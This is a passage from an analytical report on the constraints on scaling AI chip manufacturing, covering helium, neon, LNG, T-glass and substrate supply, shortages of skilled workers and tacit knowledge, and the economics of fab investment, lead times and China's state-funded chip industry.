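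TSMC's sales also show no sign of a helium shortage. In April the company forecast that revenue would rise from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to between $39 billion and $40.2 billion in the second, though it expected some gases and chemicals to cost more (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). In June C.C. Wei said chip supply was tight because demand had outgrown what TSMC could make (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

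Helium stocks probably covered the first weeks, but they are unlikely to explain eight months without closures. The better explanation is that chipmakers can outbid helium's many other users, as Small (2026) predicted in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*. If 30% of world supply disappears, fabs can still run normally as long as they need less than the remaining 70% and the gas reaches them. Other users have to pay more or use less. Hospitals, for example, can refit MRI scanners to recycle their helium.

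Bidding more for helium does not restore the capacity Qatar's plants have lost, and some analysts expect the recovery to take about five years. Fabs also need more helium per wafer as they use more EUV, and the US government sold its helium reserve in 2024. Another large outage before Qatar recovers would therefore be harder to absorb.

#### Neon

The lasers in DUV lithography machines use neon. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine supplied much of the neon pure enough for chipmaking. Strategy for Industry's *Digital & Technology Global Critical Significance* gives Ukraine's share as 70% in one place and about 45% to 54% in another. After the invasion, chipmakers looked urgently for other suppliers, and neon prices at times rose by more than 500%.

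No major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. Chipmakers could also easily absorb the price rise, because neon is such a small part of a wafer's cost. South Korea responded by looking for suppliers elsewhere and developing its own production. Companies can extract neon from the air in any country if they have the right plant. New sources of helium take longer to develop, because most helium comes from certain natural gas fields.

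#### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

The Middle East crisis also threatened the electricity supply to Taiwan's fabs. Natural gas generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and about a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) came from Qatar, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience*. Qatari gas therefore produced about 16% of the island's electricity. TSMC alone uses almost 10%. Taiwan had only 11 days of gas in storage, and the Atlantic Council warned that a long crisis could lead to power rationing.

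Taiwan's government bought replacement cargoes, first enough to last through April and then enough to last until at least May. In June the state energy company CPC hoped to receive Qatari gas again from September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). By late July the conflict had spread to the Red Sea, but Taiwan's energy supply was still stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

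Paying more for gas worked here because tankers from Australia, the United States and elsewhere could still reach Taiwan. If they could not, a higher bid would not bring in any, and the gas in storage would last less than two weeks.

### Materials that need new plants and qualification

#### Glass cloth and substrates

The substrates under AI chip packages contain glass-fibre cloth. AI chips need a type called T-glass, which expands very little when heated. Without it, a large substrate can warp and its fine wiring can break. The Japanese company Nittobo supplies about 90% of the world's T-glass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

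Other companies have more capacity than that share suggests. ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다* gives these estimates from the market research firm Prismark:

| Maker | T-glass capacity in early 2026 (square metres) |
|---|---|
| Nittobo | 500,000 |
| Taiwan Glass | 100,000 |
| Grace Fabric | 100,000 |
| Taishan Glass | 50,000–100,000 |
| Nan Ya Plastics | 50,000 |

By these figures Nittobo has only about 60% of capacity. The difference probably comes from quality. Its rivals have low yields, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon want only Nittobo's cloth. The three companies are testing alternatives, but an industry source told ZDNet Korea that the quality gap is still large.

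Nittobo cannot expand quickly. It melts T-glass in special electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spins it into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. It is tripling capacity at its plant in Fukushima, but the new supply will not reach customers until mid-2027. In November Nittobo announced another ¥20 billion ($127 million) of investment, which should bring capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*).

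That is growth of about 38% a year. TSMC's CoWoS capacity is roughly doubling in 2026 and should grow by at least another 40% in 2027, and larger packages each need more cloth. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Prismark forecast in March that the shortage of Nittobo's cloth would be even larger in 2028. It also expects rivals to have 45% of capacity by then, so the overall shortage could ease if chip designers accepted the rivals' cloth.

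Nittobo is held back by the time it takes to build furnaces, not by a lack of money. In May it raised its investment budget for fiscal 2024 to 2027 by half, to ¥120 billion, and said it had no plans to raise T-glass prices because expanding supply came first (陳, *黃仁勳曾親自拜訪的日東紡意外宣布T-glass暫不漲價*). The whole budget is about $760 million, or 1.5% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so any large AI company could pay for it.

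Some ways to get more cloth are quicker. Nittobo has hired a competitor, Nan Ya, to weave some of its cloth, and expects Nan Ya's share to reach about 20% by 2027. A rich buyer could also pay Nittobo's rivals to run at full speed and throw away whatever failed inspection. If half of their cloth were good enough (an invented figure), they could supply up to a third as much as Nittobo does. Chip designers would have to qualify the rivals' cloth before it could be used.

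So far the shortage seems to have hurt smaller buyers more than Nvidia. The wait for copper-clad laminate, the board material that contains the cloth, has grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. Nvidia approached Nittobo directly to secure its share, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has all the packaging and components it needs. If he is right, the shortage of glass cloth for now affects who can make AI chips more than how many the industry makes in total.

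Capacity for finished substrates also takes years to add. The Japanese substrate maker Ibiden announced a further ¥151 billion of investment in October 2026, and its new capacity for Intel will be available only from 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*).

#### Blank wafers and refined metals

Blank silicon wafers could run short if AI chip production grows very fast. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 231,000 wafers, counting both logic and memory. Going from 20 to 100 gigawatts a year would take about 18 million more wafers a year, more than TSMC shipped in 2025. Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and the few other wafer makers would have to build new plants, and fabs would have to qualify the wafers from those plants.

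Some of the inputs with the most concentrated supply are metals. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, which some chips need in place of silicon. It required export licences for gallium from 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and prices outside China rose sharply. But gallium is not geologically rare, and companies recover it as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it too. Akimitsu finds the same pattern in silicon metal, the raw material for wafers. China makes 87% of it, though it comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals. New refineries elsewhere could therefore end China's dominance of both, but not within months.

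### Inputs with no known substitute

Experts often say that a material can't be replaced, and they are often right. Tom's Hardware reported that helium has no viable substitute in any of its four main uses in fabs. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could replace helium in some uses, but might cost 10,000 times as much.

A fab that has no substitute for a material can keep running if it can get the same material elsewhere. In the neon shortage of 2022 and the helium shortage of 2026, chipmakers kept using the same gases by finding other suppliers and outbidding other users. Money could fix both shortages, although at first it looked as if it could not.

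These examples are only partly reassuring, because about half of the world's neon and two-thirds of its helium still came from elsewhere, and other industries could give some up. But if a fire or an earthquake closed Nittobo's furnaces, chipmakers would lose nearly all the T-glass cloth that AI chip designers accept, and no other industry has a large supply to sell. Designers could probably use smaller packages with ordinary glass cloth, or accept more failures with rivals' T-glass, but either change would need new designs and testing. Money could do little for perhaps a year or more, but over several years it could pay for new furnaces elsewhere.

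The most exposed inputs are therefore specialised products from one or two sites, and they can be hard to identify. After the strikes on Qatar, South Korea's government began checking 14 kinds of chipmaking materials and equipment whose supply depended heavily on the Middle East. One concern was bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits. South Korea buys 90% of its bromine from Israel.

Stockpiles are a cheap protection against a sudden loss of supply. If raw materials make up 5% of the value of chips, a year's reserve would cost about 5% of the value of a year's chip production. At a 10% cost of capital, holding it would cost another 0.5% a year, plus storage. Glass cloth and metals keep well, but photoresist expires and liquid helium slowly boils away, so reserves of these have to be smaller. Companies also have to build reserves while supply is plentiful. A buyer who stockpiled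 T-glass now would leave other companies with less for the packages they could ship this year.

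## Skilled people and unwritten know-how

Chipmakers can stockpile metals and glass cloth, but not experience. At a ceremony in June 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said he had been worrying about water for the company's fabs in Taiwan, but that "what we still lack most is talent", according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's president was present, so the remark was partly a request for help. Two years earlier, The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) had suggested that a lack of workers might become the AI industry's biggest obstacle, though so far packaging, memory and cleanroom space have run short first.

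The industry depends on four groups of people, who take very different amounts of time to train. Construction workers build the fabs. Technicians run and repair the tools. Process and equipment engineers decide how each tool should work and investigate the causes of defects. A much smaller group of specialists, at companies such as Zeiss and ASML, builds the machines that are hardest to make.

### Forecasts of the shortage

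The United States will need about 189,000 more chip workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. These figures come from a 2026 analysis by the consultancy McKinsey and two training organisations, reported in In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. One of those organisations is the foundation of the trade association SEMI, which expects a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030. If that is right, the country is on course to find only 32,000 to 62,000 of the workers it needs.

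Other forecasts differ. SIA's *America Faces Significant Shortage of Tech Workers in Semiconductor Industry* (2023) predicted a shortfall of 67,000 workers by 2030. In March 2026, SEMI (2026) still gave a range of 59,000 to 146,000 for 2029. Worldwide, SEMI expects the industry to need about a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*.

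These forecasts reveal little about what unlimited money could do. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* notes that its figure assumes current trends continue. Much higher pay would change those trends. The trade associations also have an interest in public funding for training. US employment in making chips and electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). This doesn't refute the forecasts, because many new fabs have yet to hire their staff, but it suggests that most of the shortage is still to come.

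### Construction workers

Fab projects in Arizona and Ohio reportedly ran late and over budget because they lacked skilled workers, especially electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this the first major test of American plans to build more fabs. In the United States, an electrician's or pipefitter's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

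Companies are starting 20 fabs and production lines in 2026. Even if each took 35 million hours of work to build, as Exyte estimates for a large fab, together they would need only about 140,000 people for two and a half years. Tens of millions of people work in construction, so higher pay could attract enough of them fairly quickly. Most would come from other building projects, which would help chip production as much as training new electricians, unless those projects are the data centres that will use the chips.

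Cleanroom experience is harder to find, because people get it by building fabs. Hassan Khan, who helped distribute US chip subsidies, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* that companies such as TSMC build faster than they used to because their crews are building copies of earlier fabs. Karsten and Koslosky warn that these crews may disperse when the current boom ends. A buyer with unlimited money could prevent this by ordering the next fab before the crew finishes the current one.

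Workers also have to live near the fab. Dan Kim, the subsidy programme's former chief economist, says a fab in Taiwan or South Korea can call a specialised plumber at 3 a.m. and get an immediate repair, which isn't always possible in the United States. Paying people to be on call would help, but a region with one fab has too little work to support many such specialists.

### Technicians

Technicians install, maintain, calibrate and repair the tools. They hold nearly half of the jobs at American foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies. In 2022, 82% of these jobs required no more than a high school diploma. Training ranges from short courses to associate's degrees, which normally take two years. Intel is also testing a one-year apprenticeship for technicians who look after a fab's utilities, and pays apprentices as full-time employees from the first day.

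The Samsung engineer argues that technicians are not the real limit on chip production, because entry-level training takes from a few weeks to two years and funding can readily expand it. Industry experts at a May 2025 workshop held by Karsten and Koslosky's centre largely agreed, and worried less about technicians than about people with advanced degrees. Experience in Arizona also supports this view. More than 900 people there completed a ten-day course that Intel and TSMC had helped to create, but many of those who answered a survey were still looking for work, partly because employers had slowed their hiring.

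A ten-day course covers cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools, so its graduates cannot repair an EUV machine. Colleges struggle to expand longer courses because training equipment is expensive and soon becomes obsolete, instructors can earn far more in industry, and new courses often wait a long time for official approval. Money can solve the equipment and pay problems.

The engineer is probably right about most technicians. Even the fastest fab projects take about two years, long enough for a student to complete an associate's degree. A chipmaker that starts training people when it breaks ground can have them ready for the first wafers, though it will still need some experienced technicians to supervise them.

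### Engineers and what they know

Scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American fab workforce. Chip companies said in a 2023 government survey that engineers from other industries need one to two years of additional training. The skills are unusually specific. Karsten and Koslosky found that American job advertisements for chip manufacturing mention micro manufacturing skills 429 times as often as job advertisements in general.

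Higher pay could enlarge this group, but slowly. Only about 3% of American engineering graduates go into the chip industry, and software and AI jobs often pay more. If higher salaries raised the share to 6%, recruitment would double, but those hired in 2027 would not be fully useful until 2028 or 2029. Researchers with doctorates take longer still. International students earned about 60% of the relevant advanced degrees in the United States in 2024, so visa rules limit how many of them American fabs can hire.

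Sustained government funding in South Korea paid for many students to take master's degrees and doctorates in fields such as electrical engineering and materials science. Kim, who used to work for the memory maker SK Hynix, recalls its chief executive saying that investment in the workforce was the government's most important contribution to the industry.

In the short term, however, higher pay mostly moves experienced engineers from one chipmaker to another. This can help the company that hires them, but total output rises only if they are more useful in their new jobs.

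#### Tacit knowledge

Much of what new engineers must learn is tacit knowledge, skill that people can use but cannot fully write down. A process recipe lists settings such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. An experienced engineer may also know that one tool behaves oddly for a few hours after cleaning, which strange sensor readings are harmless, and which of several hundred earlier steps to suspect when a certain defect appears. Some of this knowledge comes from past failures that nobody wrote up. Newcomers learn it by working on faults beside someone who has seen similar ones.

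Kim says that a company like TSMC or Samsung relies on a select group of its engineers for what sets it apart. They include process engineers, who improve individual steps, and integration engineers, who make the steps work together. A company that builds a fab abroad has to bring some of these people to train the local staff.

Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, says something similar about countries that try to enter the industry. "You need someone to teach you", he says in Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. But he thinks many attempts fail because, by the time a newcomer has mastered a process, its rivals have a better one and few customers want the older chips. Unlimited money could create demand for those chips, but it could not supply people to teach the process.

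Tacit knowledge is also a good reason for TSMC to copy a working process closely when it opens a new site. Engineers do not know which details matter, so the safest choice is to keep the tools, settings and materials the same. If yield is lower at the new site, they can check the few things that differ. They can also ask colleagues in Taiwan who have dealt with the same fault on the same type of tool.

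Even an exact copy of a fab needs people who can run it. TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, said in September 2026 that the company's overseas expansion faced a gap in talent management (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*).

### How fast expertise can spread

If only experts can train new experts, their number limits how fast the group can grow. Suppose that each expert teaches $k$ newcomers at a time, that training takes $T$ years, and that nobody leaves. A group of $N_0$ experts then grows after $t$ years to

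$$N = N_0\,(1+k)^{t/T}$$

The formula treats growth as smooth, but actual growth comes in steps because the first newcomers qualify only after $T$ years. The next table sets $T$ to two years for process engineers, the upper end of the survey's range, and to five years for the people who finish Zeiss's mirrors, which is an invented figure.

| Group | Newcomers per expert | Training time | Maximum growth a year |
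|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | 1 | 2 years | 41% |
| Process engineers | 2 | 2 years | 73% |
| Mirror specialists | 1 | 5 years | 15% |
| Mirror specialists | 2 | 5 years | 25% |

If the number of mirror specialists had to grow about 30% a year, as fast as ASML's planned EUV output, each specialist would need to teach almost three newcomers at once. Teaching takes time away from making mirrors, so output might fall at first. Zeiss can avoid some of this training by making each specialist more productive, and it may have started training people years ago.

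Patel puts this group at under a thousand people at Zeiss, and American workforce forecasts don't cover it. Higher pay helps least here. ASML has no other supplier for these mirrors, so Zeiss has few places to hire trained people from. Zeiss could pay its specialists to work longer hours or retire later. It could also attract more apprentices, but they would need years to learn the work.

Keeping experts matters as much as training them. Chip companies have often hired in booms and laid people off in downturns, and Karsten and Koslosky report that this has given the industry a reputation for instability. In the formula, each expert who leaves also means $k$ fewer future experts. A buyer who guaranteed orders for ten years would let companies keep their best teachers through a downturn.

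### A limit on computing power by 2034

In their 2025 workshop paper *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt examined how far AI chip manufacturing could grow over the following decade. They found that bottlenecks in people's skills and experience make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will lead to more than 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. They concluded that this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they still considered a significant expansion of production plausible.

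Their limit is enormous compared with present output. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts world production of AI chips at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia Blackwells a year. If each does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and runs without a break, a year's production can do the following amount of computing in one year:

$$5\times10^{6} \times 2\times10^{15} \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 3\times10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

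The limit is about three million times as high. It is five million times the size of the AI training runs that Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* describes as likely feasible by the end of the decade.

Continued growth would close much of the gap, but far from all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's capacity to supply computing power has doubled every 10 months. If world production grew at that rate from 2025 until the end of 2034 and every chip stayed in use, the chips made in those years could do about 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP in total, about 800 times less than the limit of 10³⁶ FLOP. Reaching the limit would require production of computing power to grow more than fivefold every year. Counting operations at lower precision, which chips do several times faster, would make little difference.

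If "cumulative computing capacity" means the total work that all these chips could do, the finding makes an explosion in chip production unlikely but allows growth well above today's rate. It would also be consistent with a shortage of people slowing production much earlier.

Money has a clearer effect on how quickly new chips go from tape-out to mass production. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, found that companies could probably speed this up by spending more than now makes economic sense. The study covers nodes already in use, so the fabs have learned the underlying process.

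### What AI could replace, teach and direct

AI labour could most easily replace engineers, because much of their work consists of studying data, comparing possible causes and choosing the next test. AI can analyse a defect from images and tool records, for example, but someone has to replace a worn part by hand. Manufacturing Today argues that automation cannot replace the professionals who design processes, maintain equipment and solve manufacturing problems, but these are very different kinds of work.

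Companies can also copy AI systems, which they cannot do with human experts. Once a system had learned a process at one fab, copies of it could start work at ten others the next day, without visas or years of supervision, and the growth formula would no longer apply to that part of the expertise. Learning the process would be harder. Tool logs and fault reports contain some of what engineers know, but much of the rest exists only in their memories. An AI system could recover part of it by questioning engineers as they work and comparing their explanations with the results. Chipmakers would have to give the system access to their most valuable secrets, so they would probably insist on running it on their own computers.

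AI could work out from sensor data which part of a tool had failed, then guide a less experienced technician through the repair with a headset, checking each step by camera. People with a few months of training might then do jobs that now require years of experience. Fabs would probably begin with routine repairs on tools they could spare, because fitting the wrong seal can ruin wafers or damage a machine. On a building site, AI could plan the work and spot mistakes early, but people would still have to weld the pipes and connect the cables.

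AI could also teach technicians. The Samsung engineer expects it to expand their training rapidly, with better courses and materials. It would help most with the shortage of instructors, since every student could have an AI tutor. Students would still need to practise on real tools, which colleges would have to buy.

The mirror specialists would benefit last. AI could calculate where a mirror still needs polishing, and recordings of experts at work could help apprentices learn. If this let each specialist teach four newcomers instead of one, the number of specialists could grow by up to 38% a year instead of 15%, enough to keep up with ASML's plans. But training takes five years, so apprentices who started in 2027 would not qualify until 2032. To get more mirrors before then, Zeiss would have to shorten the training or give apprentices simpler parts of the work.

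## What unlimited money could buy, and how soon

SK Hynix has more money than it can quickly turn into memory chips. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it ended September with 98.7 trillion won (about $74 billion) in cash, net of debt (SK hynix, 2026). Its customers want twice as much HBM as it can supply. Yet it will return about $75 billion to shareholders this year (The Business Times, *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*, 2026), which is more than TSMC's investment budget for 2026.

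SK Hynix is building new fabs and plans to invest much more in 2027. It expects the shortage to last through 2030 anyway, because the newest processes are difficult and new facilities take years to build. The company is also wary of building too much. Unlimited money could overcome that kind of caution, but it could do much less to shorten construction.

### Why demand did not bring enough factories

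AI companies could easily afford a larger chip industry. Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost $1.2 billion, and the data centre for those chips costs $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and the whole increase were passed on to that one data centre, it would cost only 2.4% more.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dean and Patel, 2025) found a similar gap for fabs. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year, and Nvidia used roughly a fifth of its capacity. So about $6 billion a year of TSMC's investment supported some $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia also pays for memory and chip design out of that revenue, but this narrows the gap only a little.

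The memory industry shows why so little of this money turned into factories. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Dylan Patel says it was clear in 2024 that AI would need far more memory, but prices took about a year to rise, and the companies waited another three to six months before building. Waiting for proof of demand therefore added more than a year to the two years it takes to build a fab.

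Makers of gas turbines took this risk in the early 2000s, when they expanded for an expected boom in electricity demand. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel recall that demand collapsed and the spare capacity almost bankrupted the manufacturers.

Orders also shrink as they pass down the supply chain. In Dylan Patel's account, AI companies know how much computing they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some of the suppliers below it plan for only half. Even small cuts add up. Suppose that Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for 80% of what their customer expects (an invented figure). Zeiss then prepares for

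$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

or 41% of the original demand.

TSMC has good reasons to doubt its customers' forecasts. Before it gave Nvidia most of its 3 nm supply, it checked whether makers of memory and circuit boards could deliver the other parts. Nvidia had also signed non-cancellable orders earlier than Google or Amazon had. Google increased its orders several times within six weeks in 2025 and had to explain the sudden change to TSMC. According to Patel, TSMC would rather make Amazon's general-purpose processors than its AI chips, because it expects demand for the processors to be steadier.

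A supplier that expands takes most of the risk, while its customers get much of the benefit. Suppose it gains $G$ if demand lasts and loses $L$ if demand collapses. It should expand only if the probability $p$ that demand lasts is high enough:

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

To use invented numbers again, suppose a parts maker is considering a new $1 billion plant. It would gain $500 million if demand lasts and lose $800 million if it does not, so it should build only if it is at least 62% sure that demand will last. If a customer pays $600 million in advance, which the parts maker keeps if the customer leaves, the possible loss falls to $200 million and the parts maker needs to be only 29% sure.

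An AI company has good reason to make that payment, since one missing part can delay a data centre worth billions. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel suggest that buyers could instead pay prices high enough for a new factory to recover its cost within a couple of years, after which a fall in demand would do the supplier little harm.

### How far customers have taken over the risk

By late 2026, memory customers had taken on a good deal of this risk. Micron's customers had committed $32 billion under long-term agreements by the end of September, mostly as cash deposits, up from $22 billion in June (The Business Times, *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*, 2026). That is about a fifth of the $150 billion in future sales under those agreements.

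SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, up from ten a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The agreements typically run for five years and cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits so that they follow through on planned orders, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Samsung has also signed agreements that it calls binding.

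In May, The Standard's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* reported that technology companies had offered to invest in dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and to pay for EUV machines. Chipmakers and customers had also discussed advance payments of 30% to 40%.

SK Hynix was cautious because it already had plenty of cash and feared that customers would want lower prices in return or tie it to particular buyers. One person familiar with the talks said the company had essentially no capacity left to sell, whatever the offer.

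In July SK Hynix committed 11.9 trillion won (about $8 billion) of its own money to EUV machines, according to *KI-Boom wird fortgesetzt* (2026). At $300 million to $400 million each, that would buy roughly 20 to 25 machines, about a third of what ASML plans to ship in 2026. Money from customers would probably have affected who got the memory first more than how much SK Hynix could make.

Deposits also protect a supplier only if the customer has money of its own. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in November the South Korean chip industry was discussing the opposite arrangement, in which chipmakers would help finance their AI customers. This might secure future orders, but the chipmakers would again bear the risk.

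Getting money to suppliers further down the chain is harder. Patel imagines an investor paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines two years later, and selling that right to a chipmaker. The payment would show ASML that demand was real, but Patel doubts ASML would agree. ASML has raised its prices only in line with improvements to its machines, so Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers may not have seen the price rises that persuaded memory makers to build.

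#### Investment by late 2026

Chipmakers are much less hesitant now than they were in March. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. In June SK Hynix announced plans to spend about $710 billion in South Korea over the coming decades. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company brought the site's timeline forward by 12 years but warned that even this would not meet demand.

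TSMC invested $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, it would have to spend $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. Some of that rise may only reflect when payments for tools fall due.

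In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It probably could not get much more equipment or construction work before the end of the year. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, because its profits are rising so fast. Analysts expect TSMC to invest $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, roughly 20% to 45% more than in 2026.

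Manufacturers are still somewhat cautious, especially in memory. SK Hynix is constructing its new buildings early, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. A buyer with unlimited money could pay SK Hynix to fill every cleanroom at once. This may be the largest gain a financial guarantee could still bring in memory, provided toolmakers can supply the machines.

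Building more fabs will not increase the supply of memory in proportion. SK Hynix's managers told investors that HBM takes more production resources than ordinary memory and that moving to newer processes now adds fewer bits than it used to (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some customers are considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12. The same number of dies would then make 50% more stacks, which could supply more accelerators, each with less memory.

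### Why speed costs extra

Even a company that is sure of demand pays more for each unit of capacity if it builds in a hurry. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. They call it convex if doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles the total cost. A simple version is

$$C = aI + bI^2$$

where $C$ is the cost in a year, $I$ is the capacity added in that year, $a$ is the cost of a unit of capacity at a relaxed pace, and $b$ sets how fast the cost of haste grows. Let one unit be 10,000 wafers a month of advanced logic. Tom's Hardware's estimate for a 2 nm line implies about $15 billion for $a$. The table sets $b$ to $1 billion, an invented figure.

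| Units added in a year | Basic cost | Cost of haste | Total | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $75 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 | $150 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion | $25 billion |
| 20 | $300 billion | $400 billion | $700 billion | $35 billion |

Expanding twice as fast costs 2.5 times as much in this example, and four times as fast costs seven times as much. In a real project, the extra money pays for overtime, inexperienced crews, tools that stand idle until a building is ready, and parallel attempts, only one of which succeeds.

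TSMC's past spending gives some idea of how much extra capacity money can buy. From 2014 to 2023, its investment grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8% a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumed that this ratio would continue, so investment growth of 50% a year would bring capacity growth of about 27% a year. But newer nodes need more expensive tools for each wafer, so part of the money bought better wafers rather than more of them. The ratio therefore overstates how much it costs to expand capacity faster, though it is hard to say by how much.

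AI companies have good reason to pay a large premium for speed. Patel says that a gigawatt of computing capacity rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Getting it a year sooner is worth up to that amount, before subtracting power and other running costs. That is about 8 to 11 times the price of the EUV machines needed to make its chips.

The formula works only when producers can increase output. ASML plans to make about 85 EUV machines in 2027 and could not deliver twice that number at any price. Higher bids only change who gets the machines until ASML's suppliers have expanded.

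### How lead times grow with scale

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of computing power would slow down because larger projects take longer. It estimated what would hold up an AI company at each level of investment, and for how long:

| Investment by one AI company | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
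| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Significantly upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years |

The two-year estimate for upgrading a fab includes 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, mostly from ASML, and then time to install it and ramp up production. For a new fab, Epoch AI started with about three years of construction and added time for permits. The figures are imprecise because the estimates end at some unspecified point between the first chips and full output.

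Epoch AI used these estimates to derive a rule that lead times grow by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale, though elsewhere in the same analysis it puts the figure at eight months.

The rule assumes that investors are unsure about their returns, so they increase their spending perhaps tenfold, wait to see whether the resulting models earn money, and then decide on the next increase. Each step takes longer than the last, so the delays add up. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's model, which accounts for lead times, gives about 2035.

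A buyer with unlimited money could order the data centres, power plants and fabs on the same day instead of waiting for returns, so individual lead times would matter more than the rule. The whole programme would take about as long as its slowest part, which is four to five years by Epoch AI's figures. Most of the delay beyond 2030 would therefore probably disappear.

Epoch AI accepts that lead times can shrink. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years, and a company can apply for permits before it has raised the money. However, the estimates leave out the time needed to train workers.

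Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years already looks too long for an experienced chipmaker. In October 2026 TSMC said it had decided to add another 3 nm fab in Tainan and expected volume production in the first half of 2028 (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, 2026). Even if TSMC made the decision some months earlier, the project would take about half as long as that estimate. TSMC already makes 3 nm chips in Tainan, so it has a working process and has suppliers and staff nearby. A new chipmaker on a new site would probably take much longer.

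### China's state-funded chip industry

China has spent more than a decade trying to build an advanced chip industry with public money. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised about 690 billion yuan (close to $100 billion) in three rounds in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Local governments and state banks have added more. These sums are large but far from unlimited, since TSMC alone invested $150 billion in five years.

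The money has achieved the most where Chinese companies could also buy foreign machines. China can make chips on the 14 nm and 7 nm nodes, and Patel says all of this capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. China also has its own companies at most steps of the supply chain, including SMIC for logic, CXMT for DRAM, YMTC for flash storage and several toolmakers. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel expect these companies to catch up with foreign rivals eventually.

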